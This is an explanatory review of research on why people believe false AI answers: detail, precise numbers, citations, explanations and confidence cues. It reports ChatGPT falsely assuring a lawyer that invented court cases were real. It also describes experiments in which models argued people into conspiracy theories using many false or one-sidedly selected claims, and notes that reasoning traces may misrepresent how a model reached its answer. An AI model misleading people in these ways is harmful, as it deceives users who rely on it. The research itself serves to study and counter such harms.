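# Why people accept false claims from AI models: detail, citations, explanations, confidence and interface design

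## What accepting a false claim means, and why readers judge by surface signs

AI models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in fluent, orderly prose, and some of what they write is untrue. Researchers call a statement the model made up a hallucination, but a model can also repeat an error from a web page or overstate what a source supports. Here, a "false claim" is any statement in a model's output that is untrue or unsupported. False claims usually look just like true ones, so people rely on cues, which are visible features, such as a citation or a precise number, that readers take as signs of reliability. Psychologists, economists, philosophers and software designers have studied which cues mislead people and why.

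In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 81 participants, none of them experts in the subjects, to rate texts from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). The researchers wrote two false texts and matched them to true ones in length, tone and scholarly style. One described a nonexistent molecule in matcha tea. The other said that silk production began in China around 2500 BCE under Emperor Xianmu of the Hua Dynasty, and that an Empress Zhilian devised a spindle system for unwinding the cocoons. Silk does come from ancient China, and Chinese legend credits an empress, Leizu, with discovering it, but the Hua Dynasty, Xianmu and Zhilian are invented. When the page showed only the text, the fabrications averaged 6.28 and the true text 5.78.

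That gap is not statistically significant. The comparison is also rough, because the only true text in that condition was about quantum computing, which lay readers may find hard to believe however it is presented. So the experiment is weak evidence that people cannot tell true from false at all. It is better evidence that ordinary readers, understandably, find a well-made fabrication credible enough to accept.

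### Doubting, checking, relying, trusting

Accepting a claim means taking it as true or acting on it, and researchers have measured this in ways that do not always agree. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on people who use AI answers to get something done, and separates three things that studies often treat as one. Skepticism is recognizing that an answer may be wrong or may need checking. Verification is checking it against at least one other source, whether or not the check finds the error. Reliance is letting the answer affect one's decision, and it is usually called overreliance when the answer is wrong.

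Whether a reader relies on a claim doesn't show whether she doubted it. A teacher writing a worksheet about silk might doubt the claim about the Hua Dynasty but print it anyway because class starts in ten minutes. She might look it up, find a page that copied the same text, and be reassured. Or she might never suspect the claim but cut the sentence because it is too long.

Magnus's *On trusting chatbots* describes a real case that ended worse. In 2023, a judge fined two American lawyers for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had doubted the decisions enough to ask ChatGPT whether they were real. ChatGPT had no access to legal databases, but it assured him that the decisions appeared in them. Asking felt like verification, but he consulted no second source, so he ended up relying on the invented decisions with more confidence than before.

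Blanchard and colleagues describe two sources of skepticism. Something in the answer may seem wrong, such as a contradiction or a clash with what the reader already knows. Or the reader may know that a certain kind of content, such as citations or medical advice, is error-prone, and examine it more closely even when it reads well. Nothing in the silk answer would seem wrong to a non-historian, so any doubt would have to come from knowing that this kind of content is error-prone.

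Trust is a feeling that people report about an answer or a system, usually on a rating scale, and it can change without any change in behavior. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues describe, an intervention lowered people's general trust in AI but did not reduce the influence of specific AI-generated falsehoods. In another, people who searched with an AI model reported a more satisfying experience even when their decisions were less accurate. A survey that finds falling trust in AI therefore does not show that people rely on it less.

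All eighteen studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate examine reliance, six examine verification, and only two examine skepticism. So when an intervention leaves reliance unchanged, researchers often cannot tell whether people had no doubts or had doubts but did not act on them.

### Two ways to accept more falsehoods

If a company adds a cue to its chatbot's answers and people begin to believe more of the false ones, the cue may have made them readier to accept any answer, true or false. Or it may have made them worse at telling true answers from false ones, an ability researchers call discrimination. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* uses signal detection theory, a framework psychologists first built to study perception, to set out the same two causes for belief in false health news.

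The framework needs two numbers. The hit rate is the share of true claims that a person accepts. The false-acceptance rate is the share of false claims that the person accepts (the technical literature says "false alarm rate"). *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence* gives the standard formula for combining them into a measure of discrimination, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-acceptance rate)

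The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. The underlying assumption is that every claim strikes a reader as more or less plausible, and that the reader accepts claims above some threshold of plausibility. True claims feel somewhat more plausible on average than false ones, but the two spreads overlap. The distance between their centers is d′, which is zero for someone who cannot tell true from false. The reader's readiness to accept is where they put the threshold, which is separate from d′.

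Here are three invented cases.

| | True answers accepted | False answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 70% | 50% | 0.52 |
| A cue that lowers the threshold | 80% | 62% | 0.54 |
| A cue that blurs the difference | 70% | 62% | 0.22 |

Without the cue, z(70%) is 0.52 and z(50%) is 0, so d′ is 0.52. In the second row z(80%) is 0.84 and z(62%) is 0.31, and the difference is 0.54 before rounding. People now fall for 62% of the false answers instead of 50%, and they are exactly as good at telling true from false as they were. In the third row they fall for the same 62%, but their discrimination has dropped by more than half. An experimenter who showed people only false answers could not distinguish the second row from the third. Plain subtraction would mislead a little as well: the gap between the two acceptance rates shrinks from 20 points to 18 in the second row, which looks like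 a small loss of discrimination and is only an effect of where the threshold sits on the curve. (All this assumes that the two spreads are equally wide, which real data may not honor.)

The distinction matters because lowering the threshold can help. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right. The threshold-lowering cue then leads people to accept 90 more true answers and 12 more false ones, which is reasonable for trivia but perhaps terrible for drug doses. If the model gets only 500 right, the same cue leads people to accept 50 more true answers and 60 more false ones. The blurring cue doesn't help at any level of accuracy, because it leads people to accept more false answers without accepting more true ones.

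Both patterns appear in experiments. In the online game Bad News, players act as fake-news producers, which is meant to teach them to recognize the tricks. *Re-examining the bad news game* describes a reanalysis of the available experiments by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, who used signal detection methods. They found that, in all but two cases, the game made players more cautious about news in general, so that they rejected more true headlines as well as more false ones, but did not make them better at telling true headlines from false ones.

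*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) reports a result closer to the third row. In the study, 405 people in Poland read four short health texts, presented as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum thread. Two texts were true and two were false, including one that promoted urine therapy. After each text, participants gave a credibility rating from 1 to 5.

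The true texts scored about the same in every format. The false ones averaged 2.17 as an article, 2.56 as a chatbot conversation and 2.83 as a forum thread, so the gap between true and false shrank from 0.99 points to 0.53 and 0.37. If the format had made readers more willing to accept any text, the true texts would have scored higher too. The false texts scored higher as a forum thread than as a chatbot conversation, but the forum page included a username that hinted at medical expertise. The study used only four texts, all shown as static screenshots, so the size of the effect could easily differ elsewhere.

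Few experiments on AI answers report both quantities. Blanchard and colleagues compiled a table of eighteen studies, and only one has signal-detection measures as its listed outcome.

### Why people rarely ask whether an answer is true

Readers often accept a claim without weighing it against any threshold. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) summarizes Levine's truth-default theory, which holds that people passively believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion, and that suspicion takes effort. As evidence, Levine points to psychology experiments, where researchers often have an assistant pose as another participant. Real participants almost never suspect this, so their rate of detecting the lie is near zero, well below the 54% or so that people manage when a researcher asks them outright to sort lies from truths.

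The philosopher Paul Grice gave a reason why such a default makes sense. He argued that conversation works because listeners presume that speakers are cooperating, which includes not saying what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for. This presumption lets listeners infer more than a speaker states. If a colleague dates the first silk to 2500 BCE, she presumably has some grounds for the figure, or she would have been less specific. Levine makes the related point in *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical* that passive belief makes efficient cooperation and communication possible. A chatbot's answer has the form of a cooperative reply, so readers are likely to make the same presumption about it, whether or not there is any evidence for what it says.

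Levine's theory is about lies, but a model that makes a false claim usually isn't lying. If anything, this should make readers less likely to give up their default of believing what they are told. Levine argues that outside the laboratory, people catch lies by checking facts, judging plausibility and thinking about motives. A reader who thinks about motives will find no reason for a chatbot to deceive anyone about silk.

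*Response* (Stel and van Dijk, 2021), a reply to Levine, cites Street's rival theory that people use reliable cues when they have them and otherwise make an educated guess, based on the fact that most communication is honest. Both theories predict a good deal of misplaced belief, but they imply different remedies. If belief is an educated guess, people who learn that a model is often wrong should guess differently, whereas if belief is passive, they may not use that knowledge until something in the moment reminds them of it.

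In the experiments Levine reviews, suspicious people caught more lies but also disbelieved more truths. Suspicion raised their threshold for believing a claim but did not make them more accurate overall. Trust as a personality trait shows a similar pattern. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* describes a replication in which trusting people believed more of what they heard but were no better or worse at detecting deception.

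*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025), which pooled 67 research articles with 194,438 participants, seems to point the other way. It found that people rated true news as clearly more accurate than false news, and erred slightly toward doubting true news. But participants had been asked to judge accuracy, and on Levine's theory that question itself triggers suspicion. Many people also distrust the news to begin with. And false news is often easier to spot because it is more sensational and surprising than true news, whereas the silk answer reads like a dull encyclopedia entry. So the result does not show that people are on guard when they use a chatbot to finish a task. It does suggest that experiments that ask people to judge accuracy understate how readily they accept the same text when nobody asks.

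### Judging by signs when checking is costly

When a doubt does arise, checking would often settle it, but it takes time. Roughly, a check is worthwhile only if the chance that the answer is wrong, multiplied by the loss from a mistake, exceeds the value of the time spent checking. If one answer in twenty is wrong and a mistake costs $40, even a perfect check is worth no more than $2 of someone's time. To apply this rule, a person needs some idea of how likely an error is, and cues provide one with almost no effort.

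Expertise would give readers a better basis for judging claims than surface signs, but people who consult a chatbot tend to lack it. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* describes this as a paradox, since people must already have the correct answer to reliably avoid being misled.

Magnus argues that five methods people use to judge unfamiliar online sources work poorly with chatbots. The first is to go by the source's authority, but a chatbot has none of its own. The second is to go by style, since a person who writes like a physicist has usually learned some physics, but a model can write that way without knowing the subject. The third is to ask whether the content is plausible, which only helps rule out absurd claims. The fourth is to test the source on a topic one knows and, if it does well, trust it on others. When Magnus tried this with ChatGPT in 2023,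 it explained a well-known argument about inductive risk quite well, then went badly wrong on a closely related thesis that only a handful of papers mention by name. The fifth is to compare several sources, but this takes time, and anyone willing to consult the others might have skipped the chatbot.

Part of this argument assumes that a chatbot's output has no connection to the world at all, which is hard to reconcile with how often models are right. The point about style depends only on the model writing as well when it is wrong as when it is right.

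### How a cue loses its value

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows exactly what goes wrong. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a human author was careful. Of careful authors 80% give references, and of careless authors 20% do. The reader sees references. The probability that the author was careful is now

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

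If 80% of careful authors and 20% of careless ones include references, seeing references should raise a reader's confidence from 50% to 80%. But if a model attaches references to 95% of its answers, whether they are right or wrong, the references don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and the reader should stay at 50%. A reader who still treats references as a sign of care will go to 80% and be overconfident by 30 percentage points.

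Human authors also lose out when readers cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote a text. Suppose half of the texts come from such a model and half from people, with good and bad work equally common in both. References then accompany 87.5% of the good texts and 57.5% of the bad ones, so seeing them raises a reader's belief that a text is good from 50% to only about 60%.

References and polish used to carry information because they took effort, and capable people found that effort easier. Economists call this costly signaling. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before AI models came into wide use, an application one standard deviation more tailored than average improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, on bids of $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring because it predicted who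 would complete the job, but it stopped predicting this once AI models were widely used. In the paper's simulation of a market where applications carry no information, employers hire the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines how employers on the same platform reacted when it launched a one-click AI writing tool in April 2023. The correlation between a tailored cover letter and a callback fell by 52%. It also fell for letters that workers had written without the tool, as expected from the arithmetic for mixed authorship. Employers gave more weight to workers' reputation scores, which are harder to fake.

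Readers can learn to discount a cue, and these employers began to within a month. But the change was largest among experienced employers, and a typical job drew about fifty bids, so they could see that the letters had become equally polished. Someone who asks a chatbot one question about silk has nothing to compare the answer with and may never find out that it was wrong.

The same surface sign can indicate higher quality in some texts and lower quality in others. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined the abstracts of scientific preprints for signs of AI help and measured how complex the writing was. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue among papers without such signs, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Peer reviewers' scores at a large machine learning conference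 showed the same reversal. The data do not establish why, though weaker authors may rely more on AI. Whatever the cause, readers who take complex writing as a good sign in AI-assisted papers will tend to favor the weaker ones.

Some cues in a model's answer may still be informative, because the argument applies only to cues that the model produces as often when it is wrong as when it is right. If a model gave references with 95% of its correct answers and 60% of its incorrect ones, a reader who thought an answer was 50% likely to be correct should raise that estimate to 61% on seeing references. Researchers have to measure how often each cue accompanies right and wrong answers for each model.

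Zhang and colleagues tested two possible signs that an answer is false. They had a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, answer 200 questions, and a second model judged 41 of the answers false. They then scored each answer on how much matching evidence a web search returned, and on how well five separate attempts at the same question agreed. They compared the scores using the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance of ranking a random false answer as more suspect than a random true one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The amount of evidence scored 0.47, but it might do better on ordinary questions, because three-quarters of these came from a test built around popular misconceptions, for which a search will find plenty of support. Agreement between attempts scored 0.60, so it carried a little information, but it can't detect a false answer that the model gives every time, such as the Hua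 Dynasty, however many times the question is repeated.

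## Detail, precise numbers and length

The false text about silk in Zhang and colleagues' experiment gives a date, an emperor, a dynasty, an empress and a machine. A reader who knows little about silk could easily take this detail as a sign that the writer had researched the subject. Apparent specificity is how precisely a text describes something through names, places, dates, quantities or mechanisms. "Silk production began around 2500 BCE under Emperor Xianmu of the Hua Dynasty" has much more of it than "Silk production began in ancient China."

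A specific sentence can be false, so specificity is different from accuracy. It is also broader than numerical precision, which concerns only how finely a figure is stated. For example, 2697 BCE is more precise than "around 2700 BCE", whichever is closer to the truth. Length is the number of words. A page-long answer can be vague, while "Zhilian invented the spindle in 2500 BCE" names a person, a device and a year in seven words. In most real answers, specificity, precision and length increase together because details take words, so it is hard to tell which of them readers respond to. Length may well have a separate effect, since Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra words did not make the answers more accurate.

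### Why a detailed claim seems more likely

Each added detail gives a claim another way to be wrong. For any two statements A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

because every situation in which both hold is also one in which B holds. Suppose that each detail in an answer has a 90% chance of being right if the ones before it are right. An answer with one detail is then wholly right 90% of the time, an answer with five details 59% of the time, and an answer with ten details 35% of the time.

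People often judge a claim to be more likely when a detail is added to it, an error that Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. Their best-known problem describes Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old philosophy graduate who had joined anti-nuclear protests as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second option, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

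A more detailed story also seemed more likely in another of the experiments, which used 115 participants at a forecasting congress in 1982, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion plus the suspension, more than three times as high. The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist. But each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody could have read the short version as "suspension but no invasion", as the forum post *Conjunction Fallacy* points out.

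Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge probability partly by how well an outcome fits a mental picture, or how naturally one event leads to another. If so, a detail should make a claim more believable only when it fits, and the results of their other problems suggest this is true. Asked about a man picked at random from a health survey, 58% of students thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. Only 29% made the mistake when the age belonged to a second, unrelated man. A suspect's motive had a similar effect to age. Students thought a man was more likely to have killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" than to have killed an employee at all. The empress's spindle system may make the silk text more believable in the same way, because it gives a reason why anyone would remember her.

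Listeners are sometimes right to let detail sway them. The conjunction rule compares two claims on the same evidence, but a detail the speaker volunteers is new evidence about the speaker. If a historian names the emperor, a listener can reasonably become more confident that silk began in China, since people who know the emperor's name usually know the country too. The full claim, emperor included, still cannot be more likely than the part about China. Inferring knowledge from detail fails with a model that will name an emperor whether or not there was one.

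### Trivial details and exact figures

Mock jurors appear to draw this kind of inference about witnesses, even from details irrelevant to the case. In *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?*, Bell describes an experiment that he and Elizabeth Loftus published in 1989. Students read a summary of a trial in which a prosecution eyewitness identified the defendant as the culprit and a defense eyewitness said it was someone else. In one version, the defense witness recalled that the culprit had dropped "a few store items". In the other, she recalled a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi. When the prosecution witness admitted that she could not remember the items, 47% of the students who read the vague version voted guilty, compared with 6% of those who read the detailed version.

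A detail as minor as a box of candy had a large effect, but the effect depended on the contrast between the witnesses. When nobody asked the prosecution witness about the items, the extra detail made no significant difference. *Degree of Detail of Eyewitness Testimony and Mock Juror Judgments* (Bell and Loftus, 1988) likewise found that the relative detail of the two sides affected verdicts in a case about a car that hit a pedestrian. By analogy, a chatbot's detail might persuade most when the reader's own memory is hazy, though these experiments involved only human witnesses.

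The students apparently reasoned that a witness who remembers the snacks also remembers the culprit's face. But Bell cites research by Wells and Leippe in which people who identified a culprit correctly were less accurate about peripheral details. The effect of minor details on jurors is also unreliable. In four later studies by Bell and Jones, such details had no significant effect on how honest a person seemed.

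Exact figures can make people seem more confident and their advice more persuasive. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* reports two experiments by Daniel Oppenheimer and his colleagues. Volunteers judged that people who gave a distance as 20.85 miles were more confident than people who said 21 miles, and in a price-guessing game they preferred advisers who suggested $63 to advisers who suggested $60. *How numeric advice precision affects advice taking* (Loschelder, 2020) reports a preregistered experiment in which 195 participants tended to follow numerical advice more as it became more precise. The pattern was not especially strong, but there was no sign that very precise advice backfired.

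Treating precise numbers as a sign of accuracy has some basis when the numbers come from people. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that people's more precise estimates tended to be more accurate, and that precision carried information beyond the confidence people reported. People who are unsure usually round, but a model can produce two decimal places as easily as a whole number.

Readers may not draw the same inference from a machine's precise number as from a person's. In *The power of precise numbers*, Zhang and Schwarz (2013) told 112 people the price of a DVD drive and asked them to guess what it had cost the retailer. When the price came from the retailer, people guessed a cost $8.20 below a round price of $30 but only $4.70 below a precise price of $29.75, so the precise price kept their guesses closer. When a computer program had supposedly averaged the prices at several stores, the gaps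 were $7.60 for the round price and $8.10 for the precise one, and precision made no difference.

Zhang and Schwarz attributed this to Grice's presumption of cooperation, which people apply to a retailer but not to a program that only outputs what it calculates. They found a similar limit when a precise number was irrelevant to the question. Telling people that a top basketball player made 50.2% of his shots, instead of 50%, raised their guesses for a player three places below him but not for one about a hundred places below.

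A chatbot falls between the retailer and the price calculator because it is a program whose answers read like a person's. The 2013 experiment also had only about 28 people in each condition, which is too few to support firm conclusions.

Another reason for caution about this older literature is that one of its findings did not replicate. Hansen and Wänke (2010), in *Truth From Language and Truth From Fit*, reported that trivia seemed truer in concrete wording. For example, "The Roe River flows into the Missouri River" should be more believable than a sentence calling the Roe a tributary of the Missouri. They found a moderate effect of 0.48 standard deviations with 46 participants. Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons, in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, repeated the experiment with 246 people in person and 220 online and found effects of 0.08 and 0.11, neither clearly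 different from zero. Their design was unusually well controlled, with paired sentences of about equal length and equal numbers of true and false statements. But it varied only how vivid the wording was, not how much the sentence specified, so it does not rule out an effect of detail.

### More claims, more persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured detail on a much larger scale in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults each chat with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. The model argued for a position on the issue, using a strategy chosen at random from eight, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values or supplying facts and evidence. Participants rated their agreement with the position before and after. The researchers then used AI models to count the fact-checkable claims in each conversation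 and rate their accuracy, after confirming on a sample that the results agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

Supplying facts was the most persuasive strategy. It moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion among all conditions tested, and for 75% among models that companies such as OpenAI, rather than the researchers, had finished training. The paper calls this number "information density", but it counts claims per conversation, not per hundred words, so a wordier model will tend to score higher.

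When conversations contained more claims, a larger share of them were inaccurate. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions averaged 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation rather than 0.9.

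The inaccurate claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. After controlling for the total number of claims, the researchers found no sign that more inaccurate claims made a conversation more persuasive. They also told one model to fabricate information, and it was no more persuasive than before. This second test is weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The researchers also measured agreement with a political position, which can increase even when a person disbelieves much of what the model says in its favor.

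In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) limited how much a model could say. In their first experiment, AI models were 4.6 points more persuasive than elite competitive debaters, four of them former world champions. The models averaged 294 words per reply and the debaters 54. The researchers then coached the debaters and restricted some of the models to replies of about 55 words, sent after a delay of about 92 seconds. An unrestricted model still beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points, but a restricted one only tied with them. The restricted model made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and participants said that its arguments were weaker and that they had learned less.

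Length, speed and the number of claims all changed together, so the experiment alone cannot show which one mattered. Statistical comparisons suggest it was the number of claims, which predicted persuasion better than the number of words when both were in the same model. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. But these are correlations among a few group averages, and they fit several explanations. Each claim may add a little persuasion, or a long list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person cares about. People may also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

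Coaching led the debaters to make 54% more claims, but they became only 1.0 point more persuasive, a gain that could easily be chance. This is weak evidence against the idea that more claims make a speaker more persuasive, because the increase was only 1.6 claims per conversation. At the 0.3 points per claim found in 2025, that would add about half a point, which is too little for an experiment of this size to detect.

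Participants seem to have barely noticed the false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with the feeling of having learned a lot. Participants did not judge individual claims, so these figures don't measure how well they could tell true claims from false ones, but they make it unlikely that participants were doing so as they read.

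### Arguing people into conspiracy theories

If many specific claims together persuade people whether or not the claims are true, a model should be able to argue people into a false belief about as easily as out of one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked with a model that the researchers had told to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again.

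| Model | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

In the first two experiments, the model was about equally effective at arguing for and against conspiracy theories, although fact-checking classified 91% of the theories as false. Participants who heard the case for a theory rated the arguments as stronger, and the information as newer to them, than those who heard the case against it. But in the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case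 for it. In the fourth, arguing against a theory changed what people said they would post on social media far more than arguing for it did.

In the third experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its arguments against the theories stayed about as effective, but its arguments for them lost nearly two-thirds of their effect. Some of the loss came from conversations in which the model was supposed to argue for a theory but started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. The model did this or refused outright about 15% of the time, and belief in the theory then fell by 14.4 points. Even when the model did argue for the theory, it raised belief only 64% as much as the standard version had.

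This suggests that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. The average conversation contained 12.6 substantive claims without the instruction and 12.0 with it, so the model made nearly as many claims but was much less persuasive. Perhaps few true facts fit a false theory well, while a model can invent details that do. A higher share of false claims did not reliably make a model more persuasive either. Claude Opus 4.6's share was less than half of Gemini 3 Pro's, but it raised belief by more. GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow the instruction to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14 points.

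The models in these experiments were instructed to mislead, and the participants had picked theories they already half believed. A chatbot that gets the origin of silk wrong is not arguing for a position, so the size of these effects is a poor guide to how many people would believe the error.

### When detail gives readers something to check

Detail also makes an answer easier to check. "Silk is very old" gives a reader nothing to look up, but a quick search for the Hua Dynasty should raise doubts. Details may also contradict one another, which a reader can notice without looking anything up. Specific answers are also useful, and a chatbot that avoided errors by never giving a date or a dose would not be much help. Tversky and Kahneman suggested valuing a message by how informative it would be if true, multiplied by the chance that it is true. By that standard, a forecast of 6% to 9% inflation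 can be better than a forecast of 3% to 12%, even though the narrower range is more likely to be wrong.

If an answer contains ten details and two are false, a reader who checks one at random has a 20% chance of finding an error, and one who checks three has a 53% chance. A few checks can therefore do much to protect a reader who treats one false detail as a reason to doubt the rest. But a model can make more claims than a reader has time to check. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, an unrestricted model made about 37 claims per conversation. Checking them all at a minute each would take over half an hour, while the typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes.

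Considering the parts of a claim separately can help people judge it, even if they don't look anything up. In one version of the heart attack problem, 65% of students wrongly gave a higher estimate for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When Tversky and Kahneman asked another group to estimate the share of men over 55 first, the error rate fell to 31%. It fell to 11% when they also asked for numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages. Fewer students treated the extra condition as extra support, though the task didn't test whether they could detect false claims.

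Specific falsehoods are also easier to correct, at least for someone who knows which claims are false. After the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, participants who had heard the case for their conspiracy theory learned that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims one by one. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points lower than before the first conversation.

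Checking the details doesn't help when they are true but the conclusion is false. Costello and colleagues found that even in the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate, standard GPT-4o raised belief in the conspiracy by 11.5 points, about as much as in the rest. It did so by emphasizing suggestive facts and leaving out the context that would have explained them. A reader could have checked every fact, found them all correct, and become more convinced.

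## Explanations and displayed reasoning

AI models usually give reasons along with their answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, call this supporting detail an explanation. An explanation in this sense describes why the answer is correct, but need not describe how the model arrived at it. For example, a model might date the first silk to 2500 BCE and add that Empress Zhilian's spindle system made it possible to unwind the cocoons. The detail about the spindle system is a reason to believe the date, but it doesn't describe how the model produced that date.

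Many models also produce a reasoning trace, text that the model writes before its answer. The trace may not be an accurate record of how the model reached the answer, even though it looks like one. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite research showing that models do not always follow their own traces, and that a trace can help a model reach the right answer without making sense to a reader. Users often see only a summary of the trace, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show summaries instead of the raw text. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses the term "reasoning representation" for whatever form users see.

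Readers do not seem to distinguish an argument for an answer from a record of how the model found it. Palod and colleagues had DeepSeek R1, whose reasoning traces are public, answer difficult exam problems. They showed some participants R1's trace and others a defense of R1's answer that a second model, DeepSeek V3, wrote afterwards. Participants rated the defense as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the trace, although V3 had played no part in finding the answer.

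An explanation can also be coherent, meaning that its statements fit one another, without being true. A contradiction proves that at least one statement is false, but the absence of contradictions is much weaker evidence that the explanation is true. The story of the Hua Dynasty, for example, is consistent even though it is invented.

### More acceptance of right and wrong answers

Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people agree with an AI system more often whether or not it was right, although researchers had once hoped explanations would help people catch its mistakes. Si and colleagues found a similar effect in 2023 with explanations from a language model, in a fact-checking study with 16 people per condition.

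In a larger experiment, Kim and colleagues asked 308 American adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants read a reply to each question from "Theta", a fictional AI model, before giving their own answer. Half of Theta's replies were wrong, half included an explanation of up to 180 words, and half included three links to web pages. Each participant saw all eight combinations of these features (a 2 × 2 × 2 design). The explanations came from ChatGPT and the links from Perplexity AI, a search engine built on language models. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

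The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The last column is d′, the measure of discrimination, calculated from the two percentages beside it.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

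The negative values mean that people accepted wrong answers more readily than right ones. This happened because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so Theta's wrong answers tended to match what people already believed. The acceptance rates are therefore a poor guide to everyday use, and only the differences between rows are informative.

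Averaged over replies with and without sources, an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 8.8 points and of wrong answers by 6.7. This is close to what would happen if explanations made people more willing to accept claims in general. Kim and colleagues found no significant evidence that the effect on agreement depended on whether Theta was right. Explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by 8.7 points in replies with sources and by 4.6 points in replies without them, though the smaller increase could be chance in a group of this size. Sources alone, by contrast, lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points.

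If accepting correct advice helps as much as accepting wrong advice hurts, the 8.8- and 6.7-point increases imply that explanations would make people more accurate with any model that is right more than about 43% of the time. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations did improve people's decisions overall, although people overrode wrong advice about equally often without them (40.0%) and with them (37.7%). According to the paper, the improvement is not evidence that people had become better at telling good advice from bad.

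Kim and colleagues' participants found explanations for wrong answers about as good as explanations for right ones. They rated how well each reply justified its answer on a scale from 1 to 7. Among replies without sources, right answers scored 2.58 without an explanation and 5.52 with one, while wrong answers scored 2.81 and 5.51. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation or sources, 65.3% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 27.6% when it gave an explanation. A follow-up question might have exposed the error, though it might also have led to another convincing explanation of the wrong answer.

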